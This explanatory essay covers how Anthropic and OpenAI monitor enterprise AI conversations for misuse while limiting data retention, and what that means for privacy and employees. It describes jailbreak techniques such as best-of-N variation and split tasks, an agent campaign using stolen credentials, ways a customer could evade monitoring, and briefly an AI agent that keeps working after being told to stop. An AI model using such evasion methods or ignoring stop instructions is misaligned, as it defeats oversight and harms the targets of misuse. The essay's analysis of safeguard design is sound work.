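Many businesses ask AI providers for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request, so that nobody can later re-identify, sell or subpoena them. The protection is not quite complete, because Anthropic may still store text where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

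In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. Within three months, OpenAI and then Anthropic had announced systems in which software still monitors a business's conversations but the business can store them itself. These systems rule out most secondary uses of the data by the AI company and allow some new ones by the customer.

### The June rule

From June 9, any organisation that used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 had to let its prompts and the models' answers be stored for 30 days. The two share one model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule changed nothing for consumers or for businesses without zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored their text. A business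 with ZDR could keep it by staying with an older model, or use the new models in a separate workspace. If it used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored text stayed in that cloud.

The rule also applies to later models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models whose abilities are a large enough advance to need this treatment, and by November it included versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The November text describes 30 days as the minimum.

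### Why Anthropic wanted to keep the text

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). To recognize these attempts as one person's repeated effort, monitoring software has to compare them, which it can't do if it discards each request after checking it.

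Attackers can also divide a harmful project into parts that look innocent. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

By this argument, the monitoring software has to keep some record of past requests, but not necessarily their full text. A provider could keep only a score for each request and look for accounts with many high scores. That would reveal much less about the customer and might catch the 300 variations. It would work badly against a new kind of attack, because the old scores would reflect only what the classifier could detect at the time, and nobody could score the text again. Keeping the text for a while is therefore reasonable, but Anthropic's help page gives no reason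 for choosing 30 days over seven.

### What Anthropic promised about the stored text

Anthropic's employees could read a stored conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. The few approved reviewers had to use software that prevented copying, downloading and export, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data, so they could check some of this themselves. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Text in a safety investigation can be kept much longer, since Anthropic's general limit for business customers' flagged chats is two years.

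The June help page gives "trust and safety purposes" as the reason for keeping the text and contains no promise about training. But according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a CNBC report, Anthropic had promised to use the data only for safety, and specifically not to train models. On September 1, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* went further and stated that the company "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

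Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 barred it from training models on customers' content, so that ban was contractually binding. The broader promise to use the stored text only for safety is weaker if it appears only in announcements and help pages, which Anthropic can edit at any time. Crisis Text Line also once made a promise that said "never", and it did not last. A customer that cares about the limit should have it written into its own contract.

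It should also ask for a definition of safety. Training a classifier to recognise cyberattacks is arguably a safety purpose, but a classifier is also a model, so one promise could be read as allowing the training and the other as forbidding it. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic settled this point for customers of its new system by not training models or classifiers on their text.

### What customers objected to

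The GDPR does not forbid a supplier to store a customer's data for 30 days, and HIPAA customers could use the new models in several configurations. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the law when it reports that banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data this way would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. But a business may have promised its own clients more protection than the law requires.

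Anthropic itself reported more specific objections. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Many regulated companies must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. A bank might accept that a person has to check a flag but insist on using one of its own employees, who already has the training and clearance.

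These customers had considerable bargaining power. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. OpenAI was competing for the same customers.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its answer to Anthropic's retention rule on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it directly with that rule.

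In the ZDR version, when a customer's program sends a prompt and OpenAI's model answers, OpenAI's existing classifiers check that exchange by itself. The text then stays in storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's software can examine related exchanges together. If the software finds a worrying pattern, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's employees don't see the conversation, even after a flag, unless the customer chooses to share it.

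The software also looks for misbehaviour by the AI system itself, such as an agent that continues working after someone tells it to stop.

By November, OpenAI's developer guide described two further arrangements. OpenAI can impose either one on a customer with ZDR by making particular models ineligible for ZDR. In the first, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on its own servers. It may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for software to review, but people do not review them unless the law requires it. In August, OpenAI had described keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff cannot copy.

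The legal exception covers at least suspected child abuse images. A customer would also want to know how OpenAI would respond to a court order for the encrypted logs, and whether it could comply without the customer's key.

The second arrangement, Safety Retention, applies when OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep the exchanges that its classifiers flag and have people read them. A business with ZDR can therefore lose it for some models, but OpenAI must tell the business in writing beforehand.

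### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, after working on it with more than 100 customers. EFS can also keep prompts and answers in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Once the text is there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.

Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this text for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. It contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversations in its own storage. The team can also feed the cases into the software it already uses to track security alerts.

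Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. In the September design, customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business that wants all three has to choose each one.

The table shows how the arrangements differ.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who at the provider may read it | Who investigates an alert |
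|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | A few reviewers, after a serious flag or a customer's request | Mainly Anthropic |
| EFS with all options | The customer | Nobody | The customer |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Nobody, except suspected abuse images | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Mainly the customer |
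| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI | Reviewers, for flagged text | OpenAI |

### What was available by December

EFS was in use by early December, but not available to everyone. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec described the system as a public beta, available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's Foundry still to come. Applying does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

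Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications. It describes this as a temporary bridge to EFS and may withdraw it, for instance in response to misuse. If Anthropic could accept ZDR for selected customers for several months, the 30-day rule was evidently not essential for every customer. A bank that Anthropic knows well is a smaller risk than an unfamiliar company with a new account, and a rule that distinguished between them from the start might have avoided much of the dispute.

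OpenAI planned to begin its rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. Its November developer guide refers customers to that paper and lists what they need for the zero data retention (ZDR) version, including their own storage. Customers who meet these requirements still need OpenAI's approval.

### What the provider can still learn

Both systems limit what a provider stores and what its employees can read, but the provider's computers must still process the text for the model to answer a prompt. The monitoring software also needs the stored text unencrypted, so the customer's key protects the text from people who break into the storage but not from the software the customer has authorised.

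The customer therefore has to trust that software and whoever runs it. If a business uses EFS directly through Anthropic, Anthropic's systems do the analysis. If it uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, that cloud provider runs the safeguards and the text never leaves its environment. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon might prefer this, since it doesn't have to trust another company with them.

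Customers could eventually check more of this for themselves. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, a processor isolates a program's memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. With remote attestation, the processor also produces a signed statement identifying the running program, and the customer can refuse to release its key to any program it hasn't approved. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems. Each update changes the program, so the customer has to inspect the new version or trust someone else's word that it is safe.

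Alerts can also reveal information about a customer. If a drug company's account produced five alerts in a week for "biology, high severity", OpenAI would have some idea of what the company's scientists were working on. But OpenAI would learn far less than it could from the conversations, and would have little to train on, publish or give to a litigant. Anyone who wants the text of the conversations has to ask the customer.

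Some useful secondary uses disappear as well. If Anthropic can't train classifiers on EFS customers' text, it can't use their false alarms to reduce later ones. An outside evaluator such as METR would also have to ask each customer for the logs of an agent that had misbehaved, and a customer might refuse because they could embarrass it. A standard contract could let customers agree in advance to share logs of serious misbehaviour by the AI system, after removing their own data.

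### Who investigates, and what happens when the customer is the abuser

Before Anthropic announced EFS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. He said ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

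If a company receives 30 alerts a day and its staff need 40 minutes for each, the alerts would take 20 hours a day, or the full working time of about three people. A large bank can afford those staff and may handle the alerts better than Anthropic could, because its staff know which employees are supposed to be testing its defences. A small clinic would probably let the alerts pile up.

If someone has stolen an engineer's password, or the engineer is attacking other companies from work, the employer has a strong reason to investigate. The system fails when the people who receive the alerts are misusing the model themselves. A criminal group using a software company as a front would in effect get a warning each time the monitoring detected its misuse.

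OpenAI has two defences against this. It still learns the category and severity of an alert, so it can suspend the account without reading the customer's text. It can also use Safety Retention to let its staff read flagged text, but it has to announce this in advance, which gives a guilty customer time to leave. OpenAI would stop the abuse on its own service but might never learn what the group had done or whom to warn.

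In its September announcement, Anthropic explains what the customer receives from a Safety Case but not what Anthropic itself learns from one. The company still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to customers on the temporary ZDR arrangement, and it keeps classifier results under its ZDR agreements. It could therefore block an obvious abuser, but the slow, well-disguised attacks that were the reason for the 30-day rule are harder to catch this way.

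Customer control of the storage creates another weakness, because a dishonest customer could try to delete or alter its logs before the monitoring software compares them. A provider could guard against this by keeping a short digital fingerprint of each record, which would reveal changes to the record but not its contents. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check. Screening customers before they join is probably a better protection, and both companies approve customers individually.

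Innocent customers who store their own data may have to reveal it to clear their names. Suppose OpenAI suspends a security firm because its legitimate tests look like an attack. OpenAI can't see the tests, so the firm may have to hand over the text to show that they were legitimate. If it refuses, it might lose access to a service its business depends on. OpenAI could reduce the pressure by accepting a report from an independent reviewer whom both sides trust.

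### Employers and their staff's conversations

Suppose Ruth had written her messages about Peter at work, in a translation tool her employer had built on Claude. EFS would probably not create a Safety Case, because it screens for threats like cyberattacks and stolen passwords, not for despair or a grudge. But her messages would be in the company's cloud account with everything else she had typed. If Peter later complained about her, someone in human resources could ask to see them.

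Employers could do this without EFS. Anthropic offers its business customers a Compliance API that lets their own software collect employees' records. On the Enterprise plan, these include chats, uploaded files and projects, and, in a test version, sessions with Claude's coding and office agents. Employers can send the records to programs that search for evidence to use in lawsuits. Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* also advertises feeding them into tools that watch for data leaks and security threats.

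EFS makes such a collection more common. Under ZDR, Anthropic kept nothing from Ruth's tool, and her employer might not have kept anything either. A company that adopts EFS with its own storage has to keep a log for the monitoring to work. According to The Stack, it can also set its own retention policy, so the design doesn't require it to delete the messages once the safety software has finished with them. Ruth's manager, who decides whether she gets promoted, may be able to search her messages by name, while Anthropic's reviewers don't know her and can't export her text.

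An employer can have good reasons to use these records to discipline staff. If an engineer told an AI agent to break into another company's database, the log would be the obvious evidence, and the monitoring exists partly to catch such people. Reading Ruth's log to settle a quarrel, or counting how often each translator asks for help, is a secondary use unrelated to cyberattacks.

Laws on workplace monitoring vary widely. American private employers can generally monitor their own systems, although some states require notice. New York requires employers that monitor email or internet use to tell new employees in writing. One sentence in an employee's first-day paperwork could meet that requirement, but it would be no closer to informed consent than a chatbot's terms of service.

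European employees have more protection. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule applies to their employer, which would struggle to argue that searching a security log for insults is compatible with the log's original purpose of preventing cyberattacks. Consent wouldn't solve the problem, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. In Germany, a works council, which represents the staff, generally has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour.

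The closest precedent is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A company had transcribed an engineer's messages to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for using a work messaging account for private purposes. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts had not established whether the company told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. The ruling did not ban such monitoring, but it requires national courts to consider whether the employer had a legitimate reason, whether it could have used a less intrusive method, and what it did with the results.

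An employer could prevent most of the harm with the access rules and audit logs that EFS already lets it set up. It could give only the security team access, delete text after 30 days unless it relates to an alert, and require a separate, recorded decision before anyone uses a conversation to discipline an employee. But the employer would have to impose these limits on itself. Anthropic and OpenAI could require them as a condition of customer-held storage, much as HIPAA requires a hospital's vendors to accept limits on patient data. Customers might resist, but the staff whose words are in the logs took no part in negotiating the terms.

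### Why consumers get neither system

People with personal accounts cannot use EFS or Private Safety Processing. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. Anthropic already stored consumers' chats before June. Ruth's private conversation therefore remains under the consumer rules, which let Anthropic keep flagged chats for years and train on them even if she has opted out.

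One practical reason for the difference is that both business systems send alerts to an organisation that can investigate its own members. A person with a private account has no security team, so an alert about a planned attack would go to the attacker. Companies also know much less about their consumers than about a bank that has signed a contract. Some consumers are in danger themselves, and if nobody at the company could read Ruth's messages, no reviewer could decide whether she or Peter needed help that night.

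These reasons justify letting a person at the company open some consumer chats, but they don't justify every other difference. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts on personal accounts, which is at least as sensitive as a bank's source code. The bank also has lawyers to negotiate its terms, while Ruth can only accept hers or go elsewhere. Anthropic's consultations for EFS covered a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue.

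A consumer version could borrow from OpenAI's Private Retention. The company would encrypt stored chats and let software examine them. It would hold the decryption keys itself, but use them to open a chat only when the software detected a serious danger. An independent body could audit each opening. This would be weaker than the business version because the company could break its own rule, and running it for hundreds of millions of people would cost money.

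The promise not to train on flagged text would be much easier to extend, because it requires no new storage, keys or security team. Anthropic would lose some real examples of misuse to train its classifiers on, but it has already accepted that loss for the businesses that use EFS.
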